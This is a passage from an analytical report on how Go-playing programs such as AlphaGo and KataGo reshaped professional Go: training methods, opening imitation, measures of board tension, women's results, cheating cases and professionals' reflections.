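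The strengths of all the links form a square table, or matrix, and tension is its largest eigenvalue, which describes how strongly a disturbance can grow as it passes repeatedly along the links. If four groups form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1. It rises to 3 if all four groups are linked to each other at that strength, but also if the pairs stay separate and each link has strength 3. High tension can mean that the whole board is interdependent or just that one local fight is very intense.

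Tension doesn't depend much on who is winning. In game 2 of Lee's match with AlphaGo, KataGo's estimate moves sharply in AlphaGo's favour at move 50, but tension peaks at move 75.

Cerioli and colleagues compared about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026 (the last period has only three years). A straight line fitted to the 12 tension figures slopes upwards and accounts for 64 percent of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643). A trend this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002).

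The straight line doesn't show when the change happened, and the results don't follow it very closely. The rise that peaked in 2016–2019 seems to have begun around 2008, but because the results are grouped into four-year periods, it could have started at any time up to 2011.

Better play alone doesn't seem to explain the increase in tension, because among amateurs tension falls steadily as players get stronger. Near-beginners' games are the tensest, even more so than games of random moves, because near-beginners fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups. Since 2016, professionals have played more like Leela Zero, whose games are slightly tenser than theirs.

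Cerioli and colleagues also checked whether professionals had adopted the programs' habits about where to play. In a collection of computer tournament games, the programs played further from the previous move than humans do, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Professionals since 2016 have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that such habits are unlikely to explain the rise in tension, and that professionals have learned from AI to coordinate the whole board.

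Their conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. The tournament programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so they are a poor model of what professionals study at home, and Leela Zero's habits were close to the human ones anyway. More importantly, playing closer to the last move and more often in contact is what raises tension in beginners' games. Professionals have also been capturing more stones, which is the main reason they now resemble the programs more. Some of the extra tension could therefore come from harder local fighting, though the changes in habit are probably too small to explain all of it.

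The rise in tension means that professionals now leave themselves more unsettled problems than their predecessors did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they play a memorized opening and then put little effort into the rest of the game. But it doesn't show whether they are inventive, since everyone could play complicated games in the same way.

### Which complaints hold up

Players are right that they keep meeting the same corner sequences. Fans also have some reason to be bored, especially since they mostly watch the top players, whose corner sequences have become the most alike. Beheim compares Go with baseball and basketball, where statistical analysis has also made teams better but their play less varied and somewhat less entertaining.

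The claim that the first 50 moves often match a program's is too strong if it means that every move is the program's first choice. Even if a player chose that move nine times in ten, independently each time, all 50 would match in only about one game in 200. Shin Jin-seo's match rate over whole games is only a little over 37 percent, according to Digital Watch. The players may have meant that they choose from the handful of moves a program recommends, which fits the evidence on agreement in the opening much better. Players also don't repeat one another's openings for anything like 50 moves, since by move 21 nearly every game has diverged from all earlier games on record.

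Global Times' prediction about memory has not come true either. Cerioli and colleagues counted the moves on which professionals lost more than three points while the result was still open. There were almost none in the first 40 moves. The rate was 5 to 10 percent between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15 percent between moves 170 and 190. A player who forgets a sequence may still lose the game in the opening, but memory is not much help in these later stages.

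None of these studies tests the complaint that personal style has disappeared. They measure the whole profession or groups within it, and two players could open identically but still differ in when they attack, what they sacrifice and how much risk they take. Choi and colleagues infer that players now put a program's judgement above their own preferences, and that inference seems fair for the first eight moves in a corner. A good test for the rest of the game would be whether players have become harder to identify from their moves, either for an expert or for a program trained to do this.

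Lee Sedol's more hopeful remark of September 2026, that players have started to play in a human way again, is also untested. The corner counts stop in 2021. Beheim's data continue to 2024, but his main measures wouldn't show a revival that began after a game's second move.

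## How do professionals train now, and who benefited?

Professional Go players now study with a program every day, usually KataGo in South Korea. They use it to review their games, prepare openings and settle questions that they once took to a teacher or a study group. Some people in Korean Go believe that this has helped women and others who had no place in the best study groups. Access to strong advice has probably become fairer, but the results these people cite could have other explanations.

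### A morning with KataGo

The fullest recent description of this training is Michelle Kim's article in MIT Technology Review, published on 27 February 2026. SheepNav's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reproduces the opening lines, which describe rooms at the Korea Baduk Association in eastern Seoul that were "once filled with the soft clatter of hands" reaching for stones. Griffin's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) reposts the rest, including an account of how Shin Jin-seo works.

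Shin opens KataGo every morning, and the program marks its recommended move with a blue spot. He follows the blue spots and rearranges the stones. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he told the magazine. Before a match, this study takes up most of his waking hours. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported in July 2026 that he spends more than ten hours a day with programs.

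A typical session starts with a game the player has just lost, or an opening he expects to meet:

1. The player loads the game, and KataGo evaluates every position. A graph of the win rate and the estimated score shows where the game turned.
2. He goes to a sharp drop in the graph. Several candidate moves appear on the board, each with a win rate, an expected score and the number of times the search has tried it.
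3. He plays the blue move and follows the program's continuation for both sides until the position settles.
4. He goes back and tries the move he had wanted to play, or the reply he was afraid of, to see how the program answers it.
5. He changes a nearby stone and repeats the test. When he can predict the blue spot, he memorises the sequence and the conditions under which it works.

A player who skips the fourth and fifth steps learns the answer for only one position. Strong players seem to spend much of their time on alternatives. A commenter on an essay by Henrik Karlsson says that casual players look for drops in the graph, while Michael Redmond explores variations at length in his online streams and relates them to similar positions he has played. The commenter is an amateur, but anyone can watch Redmond do this.

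Professionals also practise by playing against KataGo and other programs, and sometimes put the games online. Lantz says in *go lives*, his interview with Nate Morse, that these games are mostly casual.

### What the score estimate adds

KataGo estimates the win rate, the final margin, and which side will own each point on the board. It gives winning more weight than the margin, but because the margin also counts, it has an incentive to keep points when it is ahead. Its moves in a won game are therefore still worth studying. Yangcheng Evening News exaggerates when it contrasts AlphaGo, which played safe once it had a lead, with KataGo, which it calls a merciless perfectionist that fights for the largest possible margin.

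For a player reviewing his own games, the trouble with a win rate is that it mixes up the size of a mistake with the state of the game. A simple model makes this clear. Suppose the final margin varies around the estimated lead in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Then

Win rate = Φ(lead / *s*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Early in the game *s* is large, because much can still happen, and it shrinks as the board fills up. The figures below are invented, and KataGo doesn't use this formula, but its two estimates are related in roughly this way. In each row the player makes a mistake that costs two points.

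| Position | *s* | Lead before and after | Win rate before and after | Drop in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, even | 8 | 0 → −2 | 50% → 40% | 10 points |
| Opening, far ahead | 8 | +20 → +18 | 99.4% → 98.8% | 0.6 points |
| Late endgame, close | 1 | +0.5 → −1.5 | 69% → 7% | 62 points |

A player who saw only the win rate would worry about the endgame mistake and never notice the one he made when far ahead, although he misjudged the position by the same amount each time. The score estimate gives all three mistakes the same weight. It is also in points, the unit professionals already use. If a player thought he was three points ahead and KataGo estimates that he is five behind, he has misjudged something on the board by eight points and can look for it.

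KataGo's ownership prediction helps a player find where he lost points. It gives each point on the board a value from +1 (certainly Black's) to −1 (certainly White's), and the sum of these values is the expected margin before komi. If the values of twelve points in and around a black group each fall from +0.9 to +0.5, Black has lost 12 × 0.4, or 4.8 points, and the player can see that he lost them there rather than in the corner he suspected.

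Players can also measure how serious a threat is by letting one side pass and seeing how much the estimated score changes. Early in the game a pass loses about 14 points, because a seven-point advantage for the player to move becomes a seven-point advantage for the opponent. Suppose White threatens a black group and Black passes. If Black's estimated score falls by 16 points, the threat was worth little more than any other turn, and Black can safely play elsewhere. If it falls by 40, Black needed to answer. Under the model above, Black's win rate would drop from 50 percent to about 2 percent in the first case and to practically zero in the second, so both passes look disastrous by win rate.

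### A number without a reason

These figures don't show what a move is for. KataGo doesn't produce verbal explanations such as "this wall is weaker than it looks", which a human teacher would offer first.

Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, told MIT Technology Review that the program seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". She learns from it more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that even the best players had not worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. Players have still drawn some usable lessons, such as that an exchange which strengthens the opponent's wall can wait, but these apply to particular situations and don't form a new theory of the game.

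Researchers have tried to make Go programs more useful for learning. The gap between human intuition and a program's choices hinders learning, according to *Extracting Moves Peculiar to Go AI That Differ from Human Sense*, a Japanese paper from November 2022. The paper proposes a method for searching professional games for moves that a program rates well but people find hard to play. A list of such moves would save players from having to find them, but players would still have to work out the reasons for the moves themselves.

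In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and used puzzles to teach them to grandmasters. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has studied the Go concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, thinks players have so far picked up "probably only a small portion" of what they could learn. If he is right, better explanations might help professionals more than stronger programs would.

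*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), written by a competitive player who regularly reviews games with a program, argues that programs have had a minimal effect on human performance. This claim is hard to reconcile with the measured improvement in professional openings, but it is more plausible for the middle game.

### What it means to match the program 37.5 percent of the time

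Fans call Shin "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like a program. People usually cite a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, which found that 37.5 percent of his moves matched the program's, compared with an average of 28.5 percent for all players.

Neither MIT Technology Review nor Yangcheng Evening News, which repeats the figures, explains how the league calculated them. The league must have divided the number of matching moves by the number of moves examined, but the result depends on which program it used, how long the program searched, whether only the program's first choice counted, and whether the opening and endgame were included. Neither article names the season studied. It may be 2021–22, which ran from November to May and in which Shin won all 27 of his games (Trinks, 2022, American Go E-Journal).

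In a game where Shin Jin-seo makes 100 moves, the difference between him and the average player is nine moves. Comparing his rate of matching KataGo with figures from elsewhere is risky. For example, the 40 percent match that Shin and colleagues found for professionals since 1950 covers only the early part of each game, so it doesn't mean that past players were more like KataGo than Shin Jin-seo is.

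A match rate is also an odd measure of imitation. Some moves are forced, such as saving a large group that is about to die, and everyone finds them. In other positions three moves are equally good, and a player who picks one at random will match the program only a third of the time, even though none of them is a mistake. A very strong player who had never seen KataGo would match it more often than a weaker one, because the strong player and KataGo both tend to choose good moves. Shin's statement that he has to follow the program's directions "to some extent" is better evidence of its influence on him than the percentage.

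### Did programs help women?

Nam told MIT Technology Review that for decades, training meant studying under top male players, and that the most competitive practice games took place in male circles that women found hard to enter. A woman can now get strong analysis of her games from KataGo at home, without being invited into those circles. Kim Chae-young also said that "AI broke the psychological barrier." The top men used to seem invincible to her, but when she went through their games with a program, she saw that they made mistakes too.

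The best-known success is Choi Jeong's run to the final of the Samsung Cup, a major international tournament, in November 2022, where she lost to Shin. No woman had finished so high in a major open to both sexes, according to Ryu (2022), in *Choi Jeong, New History in Women's Baduk... 'World's First' Major Runner-up*. In 2024 Kim Chae-young's team won the Korean league's playoffs, in which she was the only woman taking part.

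Choi's run was a great achievement, but it was one tournament, and a woman had come close long before the programs. Rui Naiwei, a Chinese professional, reached the semi-finals of the Ing Cup, another major international event, in 1992, one round short of what Choi achieved thirty years later. In 2000 Rui beat Cho Hun-hyun to win the Guksu, one of Korea's oldest titles.

Trinks reported that Kim Eunji, then 15, won 40 games in the first half of 2022, as many as Park Jung-hwan and nine fewer than Shin. In Japan, the three professionals with the most wins in 2022 were all women. The table gives the year's figures for leading women in Korea and Japan. The Korean figures come from American Go E-Journal and run to December.

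| Player | Country | Games | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Eunji | Korea | 156 | 108 | 69% |
| Choi Jeong | Korea | 95 | 69 | 73% |
| Kim Chae-young | Korea | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| Ueno Asami | Japan | 74 | 54 | 73% |
| Fujisawa Rina | Japan | 73 | 51 | 70% |
| Nakamura Sumire | Japan | 70 | 48 | 69% |

These players win many games partly because they play many. Women can enter their own tournaments and leagues as well as the open ones, but wins against other women don't measure the gap between women and men. Age rules can also make results misleading. In July 2022 two women met in the final of the Daeju Cup, a Korean senior tournament, but it admits women from the age of 30 and men only from 50 (Trinks 2022, *Korea Go Report*).

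The extra games could also explain any real improvement. American Go E-Journal credits the Korea Baduk Association with a "robust support system" for women and gives Kim Eunji's 156 official games, or three a week, as an example. Playing that often would probably make a talented teenager stronger with or without KataGo. Both the games and the program may contribute, since a player with more games has more mistakes to review with KataGo.

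The pandemic may also have mattered. World tournaments moved online, and Asia Economy's *The Era of 'Real Baduk' with Breaths and Tremors Begins Again* describes how much players lose when they can't sit opposite an opponent and read his face. In the 2022 Samsung Cup, players in different countries met online, although Choi and Shin played their final face to face in Seoul. If reputation and physical presence had given the top men an advantage over women, playing through a screen would have reduced it at about the same time as the programs did. This is a guess, and Choi was too experienced to be easily intimidated.

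In the discussion Matovic started on a computer chess forum, one poster asked why the gap between men and women had not narrowed in chess, where strong programs have been available for much longer. Another suggested that Go had been harder for women to enter because top students used to live in their master's house. That would fit Nam's account. If programs help by replacing an exclusive circle of teachers, they should help most in a game where those teachers controlled access to good training. Chess players had long had books and databases to learn from.

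A good test would compare women's results in games against men before and after 2017, and across countries with different levels of support. Neither MIT Technology Review nor the E-Journal makes this comparison. Nam's argument about access is convincing, because women could download KataGo without being admitted to any group, but how much this raised their rankings is unknown.

### Outsiders, and the man at the top

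Shin's own career shows that players could get around the old system before the programs arrived. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News told his story in February 2021. His parents ran a Go school in Busan, and once he had outgrown their teaching he played online, often until the early hours. He had no master, unlike Shin Min-jun, who turned professional at the same time and had studied with Lee Sedol. But in the year before he qualified, Shin Jin-seo regularly played Ke Jie and several other rising young Chinese players online.

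All this happened before 2016, when outsiders could already find strong opponents, their main need, on the internet. Programs added strong criticism of their play. Even so, Shin's parents moved the family to Seoul when he was 12 so that he could train at an established academy. A computer was apparently not yet enough for a gifted child from the provinces.

MIT Technology Review reported that programs had narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. The measured gains in opening play were indeed slightly larger among the weakest professionals than among the strongest. They were also larger among younger players, so professionals with equal access to the programs did not benefit equally. Players who had spent thirty years on the old joseki had more to unlearn, and perhaps less time and patience to do so.

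The gap at the very top seems to have widened. By December 2022, Shin Jinseo had been the world's highest-rated player since 2019, had won 77 percent of his career games and had earned more prize money that year than the next three Koreans combined, according to Asia Economy's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* (2022). Yangcheng Evening News calls him the greatest beneficiary of the AI era. He was 17 when Leela Zero's development began, and might have dominated without AI.

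Still, free programs may favour the best players in some ways. Uri Blass, a poster in Matovic's thread, pointed out that top players probably have better memories, so they can learn more openings in the same hours. If everyone opens well, the later stages decide more games, and those depend on reading and judgement that a player can't prepare in advance. A player with sponsors and prize money can also more easily spend ten hours a day studying with KataGo than one who has to teach for a living.

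### Teachers, study groups and older players

Kim Chae-young learned Go from her father, who was also a professional. When programs began to change the game, she said, "I needed time to abandon everything I had learned before." Her father's lessons were presumably sound by the standards of his time, but pupils can now use a program to check any rule a teacher gives them. Some rules have failed that check, most famously the one against invading the 3-3 point early.

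Older professionals lost the power to settle an argument about a move by their reputation. In 1996 a single remark by Go Seigen could help to put an opening out of use. Today a famous player's objection carries little weight if KataGo's analysis contradicts it, and a 15-year-old with a laptop can check almost immediately. The change also protects younger players' ideas from being dismissed because of who proposed them, as long as KataGo rates those ideas well.

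Professionals still work together. Korea has a national team, whose head coach, Hong Min-pyo, commented on Shin's match against KataGo in July 2026. The group used to decide whether a move was good, but a program now does that faster. Colleagues can still suggest why a move is good, say which of several equal moves suits a particular player, and provide practice against opponents who get tired and nervous. A teacher can also stop a child from memorising KataGo's sequences without understanding them.

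It is harder to say how much group study has declined. One reporter found the rooms at the Korea Baduk Association quieter, which suggests that players do more of their work alone at a screen. But that is an impression of a single building, and people also learned to practise at home during the pandemic.

### Cheating

Once a strong program could run on an ordinary computer, a player could also use one secretly during a game. Korea had two serious cases in 2020. In January, officials at a professional qualifying tournament caught an amateur with a hidden camera and an earpiece, through which an accomplice told him a program's moves. A court later sent him to prison. The other case involved the 13-year-old professional whose moves Shin, Kim and Kim analysed. The Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year.

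In 2025, the Chinese Weiqi Association punished a young professional much more heavily, revoking her professional grade and banning her for eight years. She had consulted a program on a phone during the national championship the previous December.

Suspicions of cheating have caused trouble even without proof. In December 2022 a Chinese player beat Shin in an international semi-final and was then accused of using a program. Asia Economy discussed the accusations that month. The Chinese association found no evidence against him and suspended the professional who had publicly accused him.

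Statistics are of limited use in such disputes. Suppose an honest player matches the program on 28.5 percent of his moves, the league average. Over 100 moves, and treating the moves as independent, chance alone gives his match rate a standard deviation of

√(0.285 × 0.715 / 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

A player who copies every move from the program will stand out at once. But one who consults it on only five difficult moves, some of which he would have played anyway, raises his expected match rate by about 3.6 points, to 32.1 percent. The increase is less than one standard deviation, so a single game can't expose him, although five correct answers at critical moments could easily win it. Shin, the best player in the world, ordinarily has a match rate of 37.5 percent, two standard deviations above the average, so a simple threshold would flag him and miss the careful cheat.

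Tournament organisers therefore have to keep devices away from players. A photograph in Power's October 2022 report on the Hoban Cup, an international tournament for women's teams, shows Ueno Asami being checked for electronic devices, apparently as a routine precaution. Such checks are easier in a tournament hall than over a video link, and the major world events returned to in-person play in 2023. The Chinese professional still used her phone at a championship the following year.

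## What do other professionals say they gained and lost?

Many other professionals say they understand Go better because of the programs, and some say the programs gave them knowledge that only the top players used to have. Others miss the time when a strong player's opinion of a move was final. Professionals disagree most about whether Go is still as enjoyable and personal as it was, and their answers depend partly on their age and on what they were good at before the programs.

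### Fan Hui

Fan Hui, the first professional to lose an even match to AlphaGo, speaks of the program more warmly than almost anyone. But just before Lee's match in March 2016, he told reporters that during his games in London he had become stressed, lost confidence and started making errors, while the program stayed calm. By then, five months after those games, he felt much better. He had also said that AlphaGo was like a wall, and that if nobody had told him it was a program, he might have taken it for a slightly strange but very strong human player.

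By the time of the Seoul match, Fan Hui was advising DeepMind and playing AlphaGo regularly. After the second game, he told a Wired reporter, whose article cur.at reposted, that he now saw things on the board that he had not seen before. He was ranked 633rd in the world when he first played the program and had since climbed into the 300s. Move 37 puzzled him too, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played.

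A player ranked outside the top 600 can climb many places with a few good results, so the ranking is weak evidence. But Fan's account is consistent with researchers' later finding, based on game records, that professionals improved once they could use a program themselves. Fan was one of very few professionals who could use one in early 2016.

At the European Go Congress on 26 July 2016, Fan Hui called AlphaGo a perfect teacher, of psychology as well as of moves (Koshkina, 2016, *Fan Hui 2P*). He argued that players learn from books and professionals to label moves good or bad, while AlphaGo ignores these labels and so can play anything. A player worn out by joseki and trick plays could, he said, learn from it to enjoy looking for the best move. He compared AlphaGo to Lee Chang-ho, who was famous for showing no emotion at the board. In Quartz's *The game is amazing. Crazy. Beautiful*, Fan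 similarly said that a program can never be afraid, whereas a human's confidence lasts only "for the moment".

Fan gave the July talk on DeepMind's behalf. In February, the European Go Federation's *In the “aftermath” of AlphaGo* (2016) had printed his replies to some questions, but he was not allowed to disclose his financial terms with Google, or even say whether he had been in top form for the match. His enthusiasm still seems real, since he had more reason than most to resent the program.

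### Ke Jie

Ke Jie's opinion of AlphaGo changed more. In January 2016, after the news about Fan, he found it terrifying that a program could learn and improve, though he thought AlphaGo was still weak. He said that if a program beat him, he would want to win the next time and would be as passionate about Go as ever. He predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1. After Lee had lost two games, Ke gave himself a 60 to 70 percent chance against AlphaGo, according to Asia Pacific Memo. He had some reason for confidence, because he had beaten Lee eight times and lost to him twice.

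Around New Year 2017, Ke lost three online games to AlphaGo Master. He wrote on the Chinese social network Weibo that after people had refined their tactics for thousands of years, computers were showing that humans were completely wrong. He added that perhaps no human had come near the truth of Go.

Ke Jie played AlphaGo again in May, at the summit in Wuzhen. The program now ran on a single machine, and DeepMind estimated that it was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. The winner's prize was $1.5 million, and Ke received $300,000 for losing.

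| Game | Date | Ke's colour | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 May 2017 | Black | AlphaGo won by half a point | 289 |
| 2 | 25 May 2017 | White | Ke resigned | 155 |
| 3 | 27 May 2017 | White | Ke resigned | 209 |

Ke put his second stone of the match on a 3-3 point. Google called this a departure from his usual style and a favourite choice of AlphaGo's, so he was trying the program's own ideas against it. He lost by the smallest possible margin, but AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, so the score doesn't mean that he came close. Afterwards he said that the program had still played rather like a human the year before but was now like a god of Go.

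Ke did better for a while in the second game. About an hour in, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation. Ke believed he had a chance, and he said later that he could feel his heart pounding with excitement, which may have led him into mistakes. He lost ground on the lower side, and after about four hours AlphaGo simplified the position and was clearly winning.

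Nie Weiping, the hero of China's matches against Japan in the 1980s, arrived to commentate an hour into the third game. After only 38 moves, he told the audience, "Black has already won," according to The World of Chinese. Fourteen months earlier in Seoul, commentators had kept changing their minds about who was ahead. Nie may have based his judgment on the position, or only on knowing that AlphaGo was playing Black.

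Ke wept during that game. He resigned with about 32 minutes left on his clock, while AlphaGo had an hour and a half. He told reporters that the program was too perfect, that playing it had been painful and that he had seen no hope of winning.

Ke's later remarks in 2017 were mixed. In October, when DeepMind revealed the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, he wrote on Weibo that humans seemed superfluous to its progress. But in a statement that DeepMind published, he said the match had made him fundamentally rethink the game, which had helped him a great deal. DeepMind had an obvious reason to publish the favorable remark, but the two are compatible, since a program may not need human players and still teach them something. Ke was 19 when he played in Wuzhen and had time to use what he had learned, while Lee, at 36, may have felt he did not.

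### Thirty interviews

The fullest collection of testimony is *먼저 온 미래* ("The Future That Came First"), a 2025 Korean book by Chang Kang-myoung (also spelled Jang Kang-myeong), a novelist and former newspaper reporter. He interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six other Go experts about the shock of AlphaGo, how they adapted and what they think of the result. The professionals include Cho Hun-hyun (born 1953) and Shin Jin-seo (born 2000), according to Librairie Coréenne's *The future came first*, a bookseller's page with extracts.

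The players disagreed about whether programs had made the profession fairer or devalued it. Those who welcomed the programs had often started Go late, lacked a natural feel for the game or had no access to what the top players knew, and the programs helped them catch up. Others suddenly lost an advantage for the same reason. In Librairie Coréenne's machine translation, they lose "one of their organs", presumably because the Korean word for an organ can also mean a person's special skill.

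Chang concludes from this that members of a profession may agree to reject AI before it arrives, but once it is there, some of them will benefit and will probably call the change a good thing. By the same reasoning, a player who lost out because his main strength was his feel for the opening has a personal reason to say that programs spoiled the art of Go. These interests help explain why the two groups disagree, though they don't make either group wrong.

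In late 2024, while preparing the book, Chang said he wanted to create a new "apocalyptic narrative" about AI and use events in the Go world to warn people in other fields. He thought that humanity sometimes needs to be terrified (Asia Economy's *Jang Kangmyeong's Thoughts on Machines, Humans, and Stories*). He also reports the views of players who are glad the programs came. Thirty interviews is a large number for a profession that had about 300 members in Korea in 2016, but Chang chose whom to interview, so the balance of opinion in his book may not match that of the profession.

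### The last word on a move

The traditional Korean name for the rank of 9 dan is *ip shin*, someone who has entered the realm of the gods. Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, an essay by a Korean amateur who was a philosophy student in 2016, says professionals took this seriously. They used to discuss how many handicap stones a top player would need against the God of Go, an imaginary perfect player. Go Seigen and Lee Sedol both said two.

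They were probably too optimistic. AlphaGo was already stronger than Lee in 2016. DeepMind estimated that the version that beat Ke Jie was three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero later beat the version that had beaten Ke.

Some professionals also badly underestimated AlphaGo after its games with Fan. In an interview that the European Go Federation translated in February 2016, Luo Xihe, a Chinese former world champion, said he had played over a hundred games against a program called Zen, giving it nine stones, and won most of them. He had read that AlphaGo could give Zen four stones and win 70 percent of the time. He seems to have reasoned that he was about five stones better than AlphaGo and could safely give it four. A month later AlphaGo beat Lee without a handicap. Luo's figures were for the October version, but handicaps against a weak program are in any case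 a poor guide to the gap between two strong players, because a weak player wastes much of the advantage.

Chang writes that professionals expected AlphaGo to be strongest late in the game, where calculation matters most. It turned out to be stronger early on, in the part they considered creative, and many of them now call its play creative too. Players like Luo therefore lost some of their standing in that part of the game.

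Rank used to settle arguments about moves. Xiao Xiangfeng, a Chinese writer, recalls that when Nie Weiping once criticised a move by Ma Xiaochun, Ma answered that he was a world champion and asked whether Nie could even understand it. Xiao attributes Ma's reply partly to temper, but nobody could have proved Ma wrong. Now an ordinary player with a Go program can comment online on world champions' games.

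Chang counts this as a loss. For the professionals he describes, pride in being the highest authority on Go was part of the job, and that pride has suffered even though the job still exists. Fans now want commentators to explain the program's recommendations clearly more than they want the commentators' own opinions.

The Korean amateur in Go Magic disagrees. He compares AlphaGo to the printing press, because before AlphaGo only professionals and people who could afford lessons had access to the best teachers. Players no longer have to take a senior player's word for anything. This is the same change Chang describes, seen by someone who used to have to ask. The gain to millions of amateurs probably outweighs the loss to a few hundred professionals, though that is little comfort to someone who left school at 12 to become an authority.

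### Answers and permission

In February 2016, Shi Yue, another Chinese world champion, was looking forward to having a strong program. He said that if one became available to the public, he would play it every day and try different tactics to learn more about Go. Professionals did roughly this from late 2017. Shi also called AlphaGo a tool that people had invented, and said that players would have to use it before they could judge its strengths and weaknesses.

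Chang calls the idea that AI is just a tool naive. He argues that even people who don't use it find that what they value has changed, because others do. This is certainly true in Go. A professional who never opens KataGo still faces opponents who have prepared with it and fans who grade his moves by its evaluations. Shi's attitude suits a player who wants to learn, but it doesn't help one who would rather have gone on as before, because he can't choose to play in a world without programs.

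Some players found it a relief to have AI's answers, while others found it a burden. Chang writes that professionals had to erase theories they had known all their lives and learn Go again. Kim Chae-young has said much the same about giving up her father's lessons. Younger players had less to erase. Shin, for example, was already a professional when the match in Seoul ended, but he didn't turn 16 until two days later.

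Fan promised in a July 2016 talk that AlphaGo would free players from fixed ideas of good and bad moves, and Zhou Ruiyang said in 2017 that it had. But Hajin Lee complains that everyone now imitates the programs. The game records support both sides, since professionals now play moves that teachers used to forbid but choose from fewer corner sequences than before. Fan also foresaw the decline of the Chinese opening when, in the same talk, he showed an attachment that AlphaGo favored and suggested that the opening might never be the same.

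### Personal style

Chang thinks Shin is very different from earlier champions such as Cho Hun-hyun, Lee Chang-ho and Lee Sedol because Shin chose AI as his teacher instead of people. This slightly oversimplifies Shin's training, since he was already a professional before AlphaGo and had learned mostly from human opponents.

Shin's autobiography, as Go Magic summarises it, also gives other players a prominent part in how he became a champion. He credits a lucky win that ended a run of ten losses and gave him the confidence to finally beat Ke Jie. He then had to survive in the Chinese league, where dozens of players were strong enough to win a world title. Although KataGo can teach him better moves, he apparently needed human rivals to learn that he could win.

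Michael Redmond often says he doesn't like to play the sequence a program prefers, which shows that a player can keep some of his own taste. This is easier for Redmond, who is in his sixties and best known today as a commentator, than for someone trying to qualify for a title match.

Some professionals told Chang that they would play a kind of Go that only humans can play. When he asked what it consisted of, they mentioned mistakes, facial expressions, gestures and the stories around a game. Chang objects that none of these has anything to do with playing well. The objection is good because these players once prided themselves on the quality of their moves, and spectators can enjoy the expressions and stories of much weaker players. But the professionals may have given up too quickly on finding a personal style in the moves themselves. Several moves are often about equally good, and a player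 who regularly chooses the one that leads to a fight has a style without playing worse.

Professionals can also welcome a shared way of playing. In August 2026, two foreign students played in an exhibition at the World University Go Championship at Fudan University in Shanghai. One participant was surprised to find them much stronger than their grade of amateur 2 dan, and said that many of their opening ideas matched the participant's own. Chang Hao, a Chinese former world champion, thought they deserved amateur 5 dan (Xinmin Weekly (2026)). It is unclear whether the students learned these ideas from a program. But a professional who wants Go to spread abroad will be pleased when strangers play the same way, though one who spent years developing a personal style may not be.

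### Is it still enjoyable?

During game 2 in Seoul, Redmond told viewers that Lee had something new and unique to think about. "This is a reason people become pros," he said. Players who love working things out enjoy a move nobody has seen before, at least if it doesn't lose them the game. Iyama Yuta, Japan's top player, called the results of the first games "frightening", though he was speaking mid-match and this was a first reaction. Shibano Toramaru, who is ten years younger than Iyama, later wrote a book explaining the new openings.

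Chou Chun-hsun, a Taiwanese former world champion, had more time to prepare himself. He first played a Go program in 1998 and won easily after giving it a six-stone handicap. As the programs improved, he came under pressure when he gave them four stones. He knew that people would eventually lose, but had not expected it before about 2020. He thought Go was culture and art and should never have been treated as a sport, and he saw defeat by a computer as a reason to treat it as culture and art again.

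This is almost the opposite of Lee Sedol's complaint that programs turned an art into a mind sport, but the two men mean different things by art. Lee mainly meant the discovery of new ideas, which is harder once a program has the answers. Programs don't take away what Chou had in mind, the benefits and joy people get from learning the game. He was also speaking in February 2016, when he still expected Lee to win and nobody yet had to spend the working day studying with a program.

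Others had mixed feelings from the start. Li Ting, a Chinese professional 1 dan and vice president of the European Go Federation, was sad as a player that a computer had overtaken her profession. As a promoter of Go, she also saw a chance to attract people in Europe and America to the game. Gu Li wondered whether computers would rule the world now that they had mastered Go. Chang Hao thought of the film *The Terminator*, then decided that people are anxious before any revolution and should think about how to face it.

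Ten years later, the older champions sound calmer. Chang Hao told reporters in August 2026 that the anniversary made it an especially meaningful time to talk about AI's influence on society, and added that chess players had faced computers before Go players did. In May, Lee Chang-ho appeared with Lee Sedol at UNIST, the university where Lee Sedol teaches. Asia Economy's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* sums up their message as advice to ask one's own questions, because AI can supply answers faster but people must decide what to ask and make the answers their own. The advice is sensible and close to how Shin studies, but it also suits a university audience, and it doesn't tell us whether either man enjoys Go as much as he used to.

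### The people who watch

The matches briefly brought Go an enormous audience. Google Korea reported in March 2016 that tens of millions of people in China had watched Lee's games live and that a hashtag about the match had drawn 200 million page views on Weibo. Americans searched much more often for Go rules and Go boards. In his 2024 essay for Google, Lee wrote that the game had become more popular in Korea after the match.

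The Korean amateur in Go Magic remembers this attention less fondly. His friends suddenly asked him about a game they had found boring, but he knew that the hype, not the game, had drawn them. China also limited the audience for Ke's match by barring live streams of it.

In 2016 viewers depended on the commentators. Now anyone can follow a program's win rate during a game, which makes it easier for beginners to see when something important has happened. But viewers who know which move the program rates highest may judge a professional by whether he finds it, and lose interest in how he thinks.

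Fans can now support their criticism with a program's numbers, but they could be harsh before they had programs. After game 2 in Seoul, Fan Hui complained about people online who had attacked Lee's play. "Be gentle with Lee Sedol," he told Wired.

According to Chang, professionals who improve quickly are now suspected of using AI, whereas they would once have been praised for their talent or hard work. In February 2016, Chang Hao said that even complete defeat by computers would be good for Go as long as tournaments could prevent cheating, which they haven't fully managed to do.

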